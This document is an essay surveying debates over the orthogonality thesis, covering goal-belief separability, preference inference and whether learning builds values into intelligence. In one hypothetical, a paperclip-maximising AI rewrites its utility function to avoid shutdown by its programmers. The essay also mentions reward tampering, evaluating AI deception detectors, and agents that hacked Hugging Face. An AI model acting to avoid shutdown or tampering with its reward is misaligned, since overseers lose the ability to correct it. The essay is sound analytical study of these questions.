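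The reply is persuasive as long as the agent can judge how valuable a line of research will be. This is often hard, because nobody knows beforehand which idle questions will turn out to matter. An agent with limited time might do better with a general taste for novelty than by estimating the value of every enquiry. If that taste had to be a final goal, an agent that cared only about paperclips would be at a disadvantage, which would count against the strong form of the thesis. The weak form would survive, and an agent that cared about both discovery and paperclips might be no better for people.

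### Connecting plans to actions

Armstrong's clearest argument that planning ability can serve any goal uses an *Oracle*, a superintelligent machine that does nothing but answer questions accurately, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose an engineer connects an Oracle to an agent with ordinary human ability and some goal G. The agent runs through possible actions, asks the Oracle what each would lead to and takes the one that serves G best. Armstrong thinks the pair would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that this is possible has to say that nobody could build such an Oracle, or that it would stop answering accurately when an agent with the wrong goal asked.

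The pair might be less capable than he suggests, because an agent of ordinary ability may never think to ask about the best actions. The pair would still choose far better than the agent alone. The example also assumes that prediction and goals can belong to separate parts of a system. In Jessica Taylor's view, which she calls obliqueness, minds do not divide so neatly.

Armstrong's more abstract argument uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that needs more computing power than any real machine could have. He imagines a similar agent with goal G designing a machine that could exist in our world and would serve G as well as possible. If the agent can succeed, a highly intelligent machine with goal G is possible. One commenter on a draft objected that AIXI can only maximise something it senses, such as a reward signal, so nobody can give it the goal of filling the world with diamonds. Armstrong accepted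 the correction. Yudkowsky makes the same point on Arbital, but adds that the thesis requires only that each goal have some design that can pursue it.

A sceptic might object that such arguments would also show that a superintelligence could believe 2 + 2 = 5, since the enormous space of possible minds presumably includes some that believe it. Few people would accept that conclusion. Yudkowsky concedes that the size of the space alone supports only a very weak version of the thesis, but he thinks agents use goals differently from beliefs about arithmetic. An agent that adds wrongly will make mistakes about how many paperclips a factory can produce, whereas wanting paperclips doesn't stop an agent from predicting the factory's output as well as any other agent.

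The more serious objection, which Wei Dai raised in the discussion of Armstrong's draft, is that the agent might lose its goal as it became more intelligent. Dai suggested that an agent may be able to improve itself beyond a certain point only if it has philosophical ability, meaning an ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to state formally. This ability may also lead every agent that has it to adopt one particular goal. Dai saw a connection because how to decide well and what to want are both questions about what one ought to do. He also thought that philosophical reasoning involves a dislike of anything arbitrary, and most goals might look arbitrary to a good enough philosopher.

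Armstrong replied that he had meant to show that such convergence is very unlikely, not impossible. Dai still thought "very unlikely" was too strong. A commenter asked why philosophical ability should lead to a particular goal when nobody expects this of mathematical ability. Dai's hypothesis has little positive evidence, but it describes a way the thesis could be false for the most intelligent agents and true for all others.

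Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different doubt in a discussion on Arbital. He thought that perhaps only some goals, such as those that depend directly on what the system senses, can remain stable in very powerful systems. He did not consider this the most likely possibility, but he found 99% confidence in the thesis far too high. He also thought 99% was too high for a weaker version, in which an agent with a given goal needs to be only half as efficient as its best rival, though he would call that version at least "very likely". His doubt gives no reason to expect intelligence to bring good values, because he thought human values were more likely than paperclips to be among the goals that cannot remain stable.

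### Whether a rational agent would see what is good

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants. Some of them argue that a sufficiently rational agent would discover these facts and change its goals. They often appeal to an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom discusses. A man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, even though he knows that pain on a Tuesday will hurt just as much. Many people find this irrational, not just unusual.

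If moral realists are right, some goals are mistaken, and a mind far more capable than any human's would presumably see that. Such a mind would know a great deal of mathematics, which nobody learns just by observing the world. Realists see no reason why its general ability to reason would not extend to ethics. So they expect it to realize that suffering matters and paperclips do not, and to stop making paperclips.

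Bostrom answers that his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality in this fuller sense. The man in Parfit's example might be irrational and still excel at prediction and planning. This distinction is more than verbal, because people who worry about powerful machines need to know whether a superb planner could lack whatever faculty lets an agent see what is worth wanting, and realism alone doesn't rule that out.

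According to Häggström, the realist needs three claims to be true together, a combination he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". There must be moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and learning them must compel the agent to act accordingly. An agent might fail to learn the facts because much reasoning consists of removing inconsistencies, and a wish for as many paperclips as possible can be consistent. It might also know that an action is wrong and do it anyway.

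The link between moral judgement and motivation would have to be necessary, holding for every sufficiently intelligent agent. People usually feel some pull towards what they think is right, but that isn't enough, because the pull may come from human nature or upbringing. Hume, for instance, would say that it comes from calm passions they already had, such as benevolence. Philosophers who think the link is necessary often mean something weaker than the realist needs here. As Yudkowsky explains on Arbital, they may mean that a speaker who calls an action right is partly saying that it motivates her. This doesn't apply to a machine that never considers what is right. Such a machine only works out which action will lead to the most paperclips, a factual question that it can answer correctly without disagreeing with anyone about morality.

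Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people without any prior desire. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override such beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Or its mind might be so unlike ours that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires. Bostrom doesn't show that the thesis would be true if Hume was wrong, and realists can dispute each of these possibilities. They might say, for example, that reflection weakens even strong desires, as when someone decides that a feeling of disgust is no reason to condemn a harmless act.

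The realist's combination of claims may be less improbable than the name "Tall Order" suggests. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that moral facts exist, a 60% chance that intelligent agents could learn them if they do, and a 60% chance that learning them would motivate every such agent. That person would give the combination a probability of about 22%. Häggström is sceptical of it, but he agrees that it deserves some probability, which somewhat reduces the risk from superintelligent AI.

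Even if a superintelligent machine followed the true morality, people would not necessarily be safe. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. The machine might then convert all the matter it could reach, including human beings, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Agents that rewrite their own goals

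Gandhi had good reason to refuse the pill, but an agent can sometimes serve its present goal by giving that goal up. Bostrom suggests that an agent might want to become compassionate, might drop part of a complicated goal because storing it took more resources than it was worth, or might change its goals so that others would trust it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) study cases like the last one in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*.

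In one example, two agents have to agree on how to split $100, and neither gets anything if they fail. Suppose one visibly alters its utility function so that it would hate to receive less than $80. The other will probably accept $20, because that is better than nothing. But if both do this, they cannot agree and both get nothing.

Whether the alteration pays depends on how common it is. Suppose two unaltered agents would split the money evenly, and let *q* be the share of possible opponents who have altered themselves. The average results are

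altered: 80 × (1 − *q*)

unaltered: 50 × (1 − *q*) + 20 × *q*

Altering is better if *q* is below 60%. A greedy agent could therefore have good reason, by its own standards, to become one that would sometimes rather have nothing than compromise.

The same reasoning can make an agent kinder. Suppose a machine wants only paperclips and its programmers are about to turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. If it changed its utility function to give half the weight to what they want, and could prove this, they might leave it running. It would then expect to make more paperclips than if they had turned it off.

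Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably hold in most such cases. The agent must expect that changing its goal will serve the old one, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. An agent much more powerful than everyone else would not need to bargain, so it would probably keep its goal. Many equally matched agents, however, might have to compete for the resources they need to survive. Unless they could agree to limit the competition, Miller and colleagues expect them to sacrifice almost everything they originally cared about and end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to winning allies and deterring enemies.

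They count these cases as violations of the orthogonality thesis because an agent's intelligence affects whether and how it changes its goal. But they say the cases violate only a demanding version of the thesis, which holds that more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment. They call this version "strong", though Yudkowsky uses the word differently. They do not dispute that more or less any pairing is possible in some environment. Their cases don't help the moral realist either, because the machine changes its goal in order to have more paperclips, not because it discovers that they are worthless.

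In his reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström suggests thinking of an agent's final goal as something that may move through a space of possible goals until it settles on one. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on almost any goal, while under the realist's combination of claims it could settle only on the one morality prescribes. There might also be a moderate number of goals it could settle on, in which case designers would have less freedom than the thesis suggests and would have to start the machine from a goal that led to one of the better ones. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), Häggström had surveyed objections to the thesis and to instrumental convergence, including moral realism and the messiness of human motives. He judged them "far from conclusive", but thought they called for some caution about predictions based on the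 two ideas.

### From "possible" to "likely"

Critics also accuse people who cite the thesis of conflating three claims. The modest claim is that a superintelligent agent with terrible goals is possible. A stronger one is that people have a substantial chance of building such an agent. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are completely unrelated in practice, so that a superintelligence might as well have picked its goals at random and would almost certainly be hostile to human life. The argument from paperclips supports only the modest claim. The name of the thesis adds to the confusion, because many people with some statistical training take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

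Suppose that only one in a million of the goals a machine could have would be safe for people. If the machine's goal were picked at random, with every goal equally likely, the chance of a safe one would be one in a million. If developers aimed for a safe goal and succeeded half the time, the chance would be one half, even though the number of possible goals had not changed. The probability depends on how people choose, build and test their machines, and none of the premises is about that.

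The charge is partly fair to the original papers. Bostrom says explicitly that his thesis concerns what is possible, and he suggests ways to predict an agent's goals, for example from what its designers want to build and are able to build. But he also writes that a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that valued human welfare. This is a claim about engineering, which the argument for orthogonality does not support. It may be true of programs whose goals somebody writes by hand but not of systems that learn from human examples.

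Armstrong argues more openly about likelihood. He says that if all superintelligent machines tended towards the same few goals, designers who wanted a different goal would fail even if they knew about the tendency and did everything they could to prevent it. He reasonably finds that hard to believe. But even without an irresistible tendency, machines could turn out much alike because most designers wanted similar things. If nearly all designers wanted machines with goals that people could live with, and such machines were not much harder to build than others, most machines might have such goals.

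Armstrong seems to allow for this in what he calls a Bayesian version of the thesis, which treats probability as a degree of belief. He writes that, as far as anyone knows now, people could give superintelligent machines more or less any goal, if they could build such machines at all. He expects this version to mostly stop holding by the time anyone is about to build one, because people would then know much more about the design and the builders' aims, and could expect either the goals the builders wanted or particular kinds of error. The wide range of goals in this version reflects present ignorance and is not a forecast that machines will have all sorts of goals.

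The strong form of the thesis has some bearing on which goals AI systems are likely to have. If good goals don't make an agent a better planner, then developers who choose a system only for its capability are not also selecting for good goals. Their training methods might still favour good goals, or bad ones, for other reasons.

The argument shows that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, unless something like the realist's combination of claims is true. It gives no reason to expect bad goals. If a machine plans better than any human, much may depend on its goals, but people have to work out what those goals are from its design, training and behavior.

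## Whether an agent's goals can be told apart from its beliefs

An agent's behaviour is poor evidence of its goals unless one also knows what it believes. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) describes a pizza-delivery drone that sets a pizza down in highway traffic because its map marks the highway as the delivery address. A bystander who sees only the landing can't tell whether the drone's goal was to deliver the pizza or to cause a crash. An engineer could probably find out by reading the drone's software, if the map is in one file and the goal in another. But some minds might not keep their beliefs and goals separate, in which case even a complete view of their insides might not show which is which.

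### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

People who accept the orthogonality thesis often divide a mind into beliefs, which improve with intelligence so that very intelligent agents with the same evidence end up agreeing, and final goals, which stay as they were. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, thinks that minds do not generally divide this way. She agrees that greater intelligence will not lead all agents to the same goals, but she rejects strong orthogonality, the claim that pursuing one goal rather than another adds no difficulty beyond computing how to reach it. She thinks some parts of a mind change as the agent thinks more, without becoming the same in every agent. She calls these parts *oblique*, after lines that are neither parallel nor at right angles.

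Her main model for this is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Levine explains that the method treats each statement as a stock with a price, while deduction slowly reveals more theorems. The prices must be good enough that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Some statements can never be proved or disproved from the chosen axioms, and their prices can settle at different levels for different reasoners, but those prices still move as the reasoner discovers how the statements relate to others. Taylor suspects that an agent's value judgements behave similarly.

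Suppose a woman would pay £20 to save two hundred seabirds and £21 to save twenty thousand. On reflection, she decides that each bird matters as much as any other and raises the second figure. A defender of orthogonality can say that she cared about birds all along and has corrected a calculation. But she might instead have decided that she had only wanted to do her share, and left both figures alone. If nothing in her mind had already settled which she would decide, it is hard to say that reflection merely revealed a goal she already had.

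Taylor guesses that the relation between intelligence and values is close to full convergence, though she admits she does not know what quantity she is estimating. Wei Dai replied that her view makes little practical difference, because an AI system's values matter as much as ever if superintelligent agents could end up with different values and people would endorse only some of them.

### Trading beliefs against utilities

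Taylor also argues that one can change an agent's beliefs and utilities together without changing anything it does. Suppose Ann thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 4 to her in rain and 2 in the dry, and going without is worth 0 in rain and 5 in the dry. Her neighbour Ben thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, which gives it a probability of 2/3, but whatever happens in rain matters only half as much to him as it does to Ann.

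| | Value in rain | Value in the dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, umbrella | 4 | 2 | 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 2 = 3 |
| Ann, no umbrella | 0 | 5 | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Ben, umbrella | 2 | 2 | 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 2 = 2 |
| Ben, no umbrella | 0 | 5 | 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 5 = 1.67 |

Both take the umbrella. Ben's expected values are Ann's divided by 1.5, so they would also agree about any other option, such as a raincoat or a taxi, as long as its value to Ben in rain was half its value to Ann.

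The general rule works for any agent whose actions do not affect which state of the world obtains. Let P(*s*) be the probability of state *s* and U(*a*, *s*) the value of action *a* in that state. Pick any positive number *f*(*s*) for each state and define

P′(*s*) = P(*s*) × *f*(*s*) / Z

U′(*a*, *s*) = U(*a*, *s*) / *f*(*s*)

where Z is the sum of P(*s*) × *f*(*s*) over all states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When one multiplies P′ by U′, *f*(*s*) cancels, and every action's expected value is the old one divided by Z. The ranking of actions therefore stays the same. For Ben, *f* is 2 in rain and 1 in the dry, and Z is 1.5.

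Differences in values can offset even larger differences in belief. Someone 90% sure of rain would also act like Ann if he valued taking an umbrella at 2.22 in rain and 10 in dry weather, and going without one at 0 in rain and 25 in dry weather. Watching people learn doesn't separate their goals from their beliefs either. If a forecast doubles the odds of rain for Ann, it doubles them for Ben too, and they again make the same choice.

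Taylor infers that if strong orthogonality fails for beliefs, which plainly change with intelligence, it probably fails for values too, because it is so easy to redescribe one as the other. She considers this argument weaker than some of her others, and it has a gap. Even if an outsider could describe Ann as Ben, Ann might still have a clear opinion about the weather and a clear dislike of getting wet, just as the drone may have its map and its goal in different files. The umbrella example does show that no one can work out Ann's opinion and dislike from her choices alone.

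### Assuming that utilities do not depend on the state

The usual reply is that Ben's values are odd, because he finds money half as valuable when it rains. He also thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, so he would be indifferent between a bet that pays £10 if it rains and one that pays £10 if it stays dry. Ann would be indifferent too, but because she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and values money the same in both. An observer who assumes that £10 is worth the same to a person in any weather would therefore attribute Ann's beliefs to both of them. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice, published in 1954, include an assumption of this kind, and they give each agent who satisfies them a single set of probabilities.

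The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man's wife is about to have an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. Offered a choice between $100 if she survives and $100 if a coin lands heads, he may prefer the bet on her survival, because he would get little joy from the money without her. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to him either way would wrongly conclude that he thought she was more likely to survive than die. Describing the outcome more fully, as "$100 and my wife is alive", doesn't repair the assumption, because that outcome cannot occur if she dies, so nobody can compare its value across the two states.

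Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane raised a further problem in 1990, using an example with two currencies. An observer who assumes that some goods keep the same value in every state still has to decide which ones. Suppose a foreign coin, the crown, will be worth £2 if it rains and £1 if it stays dry, and that Ann values small sums in proportion to their size. She is then indifferent between getting 10 crowns if it rains and 20 crowns if it stays dry, since either is worth £20. An observer who treats pounds as constant concludes that she gives rain a probability of 1/2, but one who treats crowns as constant concludes that she gives it 2/3, as Ben does.

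In practice, people often settle such cases by looking at the evidence the agent has seen. If it rains on half of all such days and Ben has read the records, few people would believe that he puts the chance of rain at 2/3. This inference is sensible, but it assumes that Ben responds to evidence as he should.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Ann and Ben both choose well by their own standards. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem gets worse when an observer can't assume this. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a *reward function* R and a *planner* *p*. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and weakness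 of will. The observer sees only the resulting *policy* π, the full list of what the person does in every situation, and has to find a planner and a reward function such that *p*(R) = π. The observer knows the whole policy from the start, so further watching could not help.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is. A man who plays chess every evening may love chess, or he may love only gardening and have a planner that leads him to the chessboard every time. If someone tried to help him without assuming anything about his planner, then whatever they did, he might have a reward function under which their help caused at least half of the largest loss that any course of action could cause.

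Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data can't tell an agent's goals apart from its beliefs, because three absurd explanations are among the simplest. Simplicity does settle many other inferences that the data leave open, and most people would use it to dismiss the frustrated gardener as needlessly complicated.

- **No preferences.** The reward is zero for everything, and the planner is a fixed habit of doing π.
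- **Perfect success.** The reward is 1 for exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Perfect failure.** The reward is −1 for exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Suppose a man keeps meaning to give up smoking but keeps lighting up. Most people would say that he wants to be healthy but has a weak will. The three explanations are instead that he wants nothing at all, that he wanted each cigarette at the moment he lit it, or that he hated every cigarette and everything else he ever did.

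A planner and reward function count as a simple pair if a short program specifies both, the same standard that Legg and Hutter's measure applied to environments. A program for any pair that fits the behaviour needs only a little extra code to produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines then turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs. If the shortest pair took a million bits and these conversions added 200, no absurd pair would need more than 1,000,200. The choice of programming language matters here too, but the result holds for any language in which the conversions are short.

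Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. One can reverse the sign of every reward in the ordinary account of the smoker and have the planner reverse them back. In the new account, he wants to be ill but plans as if he wanted to be well. It predicts the same behaviour as the ordinary account and is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions about what is rational, on which people disagree across cultures and sometimes with themselves. This argument could be wrong, since human behaviour might come from compact sets of wants and biases. But even then, the sensible explanation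 would only be about as short as the absurd ones, because they can be built from it with little added length.

Other measures of simplicity do not help much. If running time counts as well as length, "no preferences" is still as simple as before. Penalising only complicated rewards also favours "no preferences", while penalising only complicated planners favours "perfect success" and "perfect failure". Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complicated would exclude all three, but it would allow mixtures, such as a person who acts from habit on some occasions and succeeds perfectly on all others.

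A more promising test compares a proposed goal with the behaviour it is supposed to explain. "Checkmate the opponent's king" takes one line to write, but playing well enough to do it takes a great deal of computing, so the goal explains much about a strong engine's moves. The "perfect success" reward for the same engine is about as long as a description of all its moves, so it explains nothing. One could therefore count an agent as having a goal only if the goal and the accompanying beliefs have short descriptions, and any rule of behaviour that achieved the goal equally well would have to be much more complicated. This test excludes the three absurd pairs. It also excludes the reversed goal, because the engine's moves are a poor way to lose, but this relies on assuming that the agent is good at getting what it wants. That assumption is reasonable for a chess engine but in doubt for the smoker.

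### Assumptions that restore an answer

Assuming that people are fully rational fixes the planner, and an observer who watches them in enough different settings can then infer their preferences up to a choice of scale. Economists use a version of this assumption when they speak of revealed preference. It implies that the smoker wants to smoke. Many computer scientists make the milder assumption that people sometimes err at random but are more likely to choose an action the more they value it. This accounts for occasional slips, but someone who makes the same mistake every day will look as if they want the result. Others assume a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences.

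Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they define what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. They point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. People often agree about what others want and when those others are being foolish, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. Everyday judgements about motives can therefore stand more or less as they are, but a machine cannot learn to make them from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone.

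Looking inside an agent can also help distinguish its goals from its beliefs. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which he can beat only if he holds a pair of tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he does have them. These goals are opposites, but each leads to the same call when combined with the matching belief. If Alice were a program, an engineer might be able to tell which goal she had by reading the code. In the first case, a line of code would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. In the second, it would estimate the chance from Bob's manner and call if it was below one half. This method works only if the variables mean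 what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain don't come with such labels.

Other people's motives are easier to read than an AI system's because we usually know something about what people want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a dog near unattended food. The dog obviously wants the food, so we can infer its beliefs from what it does. With AI systems, observers are often unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, which the paper says leaves the attribution "very underdetermined". It suggests studying systems that act more, since a coding agent has more chances to do something that contradicts what it claims to believe.

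Even if an observer assumes that an agent acts on a model of the world, there are limits to how well the agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in new surroundings. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on such predictions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Investigators therefore use other evidence when they can get it, such as transcripts of an agent's reasoning. Levine reports that researchers relied on such transcripts after hundreds of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. He adds that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing their reasoning out.

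### Goals as an observer's attribution

The search for an agent's true goal may rest on a mistake. In *The Definition of Intelligence*, Richard Sutton (2016) argues that whether a system has a goal depends on the observer as well as the system. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an observer can adopt different stances towards the same thing. He says a system achieves goals if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". People living in a house can best understand its thermostat as keeping the rooms at a certain temperature. Someone repairing the thermostat needs to understand its mechanism, so on Sutton's account it has no goal for that person. Similarly, a weak player does best to think of a chess program as trying to win, while its programmer may predict it better from the code.

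This explains why people can't settle whether a thermostat "really" has a goal. It also creates a problem for Sutton's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A chess program would stop being intelligent to an observer who came to understand its code well enough, even though it would win just as many games. Armstrong's test avoids this problem because it is based on whether different starting points lead to similar outcomes. Whether the house returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window does not depend on who is watching. The observer still determines whether it is worth describing the thermostat by its outcomes.

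Sutton's proposal also doesn't settle which outcome to name as the goal. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the furnace will shut off and the house will get cold. One can say that the thermostat's goal is to keep the house warm and that it now falsely believes the house is warm, or that its goal was only to keep its own sensor warm and that it has succeeded. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, though a person living in the house might find the first more useful and an engineer testing sensors might prefer the second. For a thermostat, there may be no further fact about which is right. A more complex agent could behave in ways that favour one description. If it checked a suspicious reading against a second thermometer and then moved the candle, that would be some evidence that its goal was to keep the house warm.

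### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Beliefs and goals are also connected because an agent has to define its goal in terms of things it believes exist. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what happens when an agent replaces its *ontology*, or account of what exists. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and need not appear in its description of the world. Its old utility function is not defined for the states it now believes in, so it has no way to choose between them.

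A designer could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which do not change when its theories do. AIXI, for example, maximises its reward signal. De Blanc objects that designers want the agent to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. An agent that aimed to maximise the signal might tamper with it.

The strongest reply to the problem is that the agent can translate its goal. Let U be the utility function over the old states, and let φ be a rule that matches each new state with an old state or a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then value a new state by using U to value its old counterpart. De Blanc chooses φ so that each ontology can stand in for the other as well as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old ontology, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it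 should get nearly the same answer as if it had used the new ontology throughout.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at one of the ends. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. His program searched for a translation from ten random starting points, and the best one it found matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as we would expect. The new middle place had no clear counterpart, and the program matched it about half with the old second place and half with the old third.

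If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left, this translation would make the new middle place about half as good as the new second place. Nothing in the old goal implies that figure. It comes from a method designed to preserve predictions, which may not preserve what someone cares about. Suppose a law protects all fish, and the people who wrote it counted whales as fish. If biologists then put whales in a different group, officials would have to choose between protecting everything the old word covered and protecting only the animals biologists now call fish, however much they knew about whales.

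De Blanc acknowledges that his method is ad hoc, works only for a certain kind of model and would take too much computing for large ones. He suggests that before switching the agent on, programmers could have its goal translated into every ontology it might adopt, but they would first need to describe all those ontologies. Taylor has looked for a satisfactory translation and doubts that one exists. She argues that intelligence and goals will tend to change together, because more intelligent agents adopt more realistic ontologies and their utility functions have to be stated in those ontologies. For instance, a paperclip seems a natural thing to care about for a mind at about the human level, but less so for one that thinks in terms of fundamental physics.

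Ordinary goals often survive such changes better than this suggests. People who learned that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen still wanted to drink it. An agent could also have the goal of making whatever paperclips turn out to be, so that learning more about paperclips would change its beliefs but not its goal. This works well as long as the thing clearly still exists in the agent's new understanding of the world. It works less well for the fish, because the agent needs a rule for what counts as the same thing, and it may never have had one. Taylor's argument is therefore a real difficulty for strong orthogonality, and for anyone who hopes to write down a goal once and have its meaning stay the same. But it does little to show that a very intelligent agent could not pursue a goal close to making paperclips, and it gives no reason to think that the goals an agent ends up with will be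 better than those it started with.

### Acting from practices

*After Orthogonality*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, goes further and argues that rational people do not have final goals but act from *practices*, such as mathematics, friendship or a craft. A practice consists of characteristic actions and the habits, resources and standards of judgement that go with them. A mathematician, on this view, tries to do mathematics well, which includes making more good mathematics possible, rather than treating her work as a means to a world with more theorems. The essay sums this up as "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about honesty, for example, tries to make people more honest by honest means.

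The essay cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that mathematics that is good in one way, such as being elegant, tends to lead to mathematics that is good in many other ways. The essay argues that these connections show overall excellence to be real and worth caring about. Someone who separates means from ends might instead conclude that it matters only because it produces elegant proofs and strong theorems. If the essay is right, a mathematician could not write down her goal and hand it to someone who lacked her judgement, because she learns what good mathematics is partly by doing it.

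According to a note in the essay, one can still describe such a person as maximising a utility function, though an unnatural-looking one. Armstrong and Mindermann's "perfect success" explanation shows that any behaviour can be described this way. So the claim has to be that practices are a better description of how people deliberate than final goals are.

In another of the essay's notes, a billionaire promises to give $100 billion to research mathematics if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. Doing his best mathematics would then no longer be the most useful thing Lurie could do for mathematics. Nearly everyone would tell him to do the long division, and he would have an excellent reason to, because he wants mathematics to flourish and the money would help. That is ordinary reasoning from an end to a means. The essay treats the case as an exception, since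 it claims only that doing the best mathematics and doing the most for mathematics go together in normal circumstances. It could also class the long division as a "support practice", its name for work, such as raising money, on which a practice depends. But Lurie would still have to decide whether an hour of support was worth an hour of research. The essay calls how to do such work, including how to share out scarce resources, a fundamental question. Its best answer is to act carefully, kindly and honestly, which would not help him much with that decision.

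The view does better with honesty. For such qualities, the essay proposes that an agent add two scores, one for how honest an action is and one for how much honesty it will lead to later, with a lower maximum for the second. If the maximums are 10 and 4, telling an awkward truth might score 9 now and 1 for its later effects, for a total of 10. A lie that would somehow make the agent far more honest in future scores 0 now and at most 4 later, so the agent tells the truth. That seems right, since few people would trust an official who lied in order to be more honest later. But if Lurie scored mathematical excellence by the same rule, he would turn down the $100 billion. People seem to have some values that govern how they act and others that are wishes for something to exist or do well, whoever brings it about.

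Acting from practices also would not make an intelligent agent good. The essay concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also spread themselves, and a fanatic who wins converts by fanatical means fits the formula as well as the mathematician does.

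## Whether learning and selection build values into intelligence

A mathematician's sense of which problems are worth working on is part of what makes her good at mathematics. If other skills are like this, people and machines may pick up values as they become intelligent. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes a general argument for this view in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*.

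### Values as a guide to what matters

Heylighen starts from the number of possibilities an agent would have to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so a game could go about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, ways. No computer could examine them all. Outside chess, nobody can even list everything that might happen next. AI researchers call this the *frame problem*. An agent that tried to work out every consequence of its situation before deciding what to do would never act.

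An agent therefore has to ignore almost everything, and Heylighen thinks its values determine what it notices. For example, he calls taste a *vicarious selector*, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before natural selection can eliminate the animal. Vision likewise picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly leaves out the background. On this account, knowledge and values evolved together, because both helped animals survive.

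Heylighen then extends the argument to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Developers then train them further to give answers that people rate highly. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. An LLM avoids comparing them all by picking each word from those likely to follow the previous ones, based on what human authors tend to write. Authors mostly recommend things their readers find acceptable, so Heylighen argues that LLMs absorb human values along with human knowledge. If someone asks for a plan to maximise paperclip production, an LLM will suggest machinery and cheap materials, and Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest using human bodies at zero.

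He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to LLMs. He also thinks that forcing an LLM to care about only one thing would make it less intelligent, because it would lose the many small values that narrow its search.

Heylighen is surely right that no agent can consider everything, but an agent can decide what to consider without having values that a moral philosopher would recognise. A chess engine stops looking at a line of play when it has learned to rate the position as bad, and that learned rating is a vicarious selector for winning at chess. The network trained on misère Hex learned a different selector, suited to the opposite goal. The frame problem therefore shows that a capable agent needs some values, or something that serves the same function, but not that those values must be good. Heylighen's own claim that natural selection promotes selfishness supports this. His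 argument does count against the idea that goals are exchangeable, because an agent given a new goal would also need a new sense of what was relevant to it.

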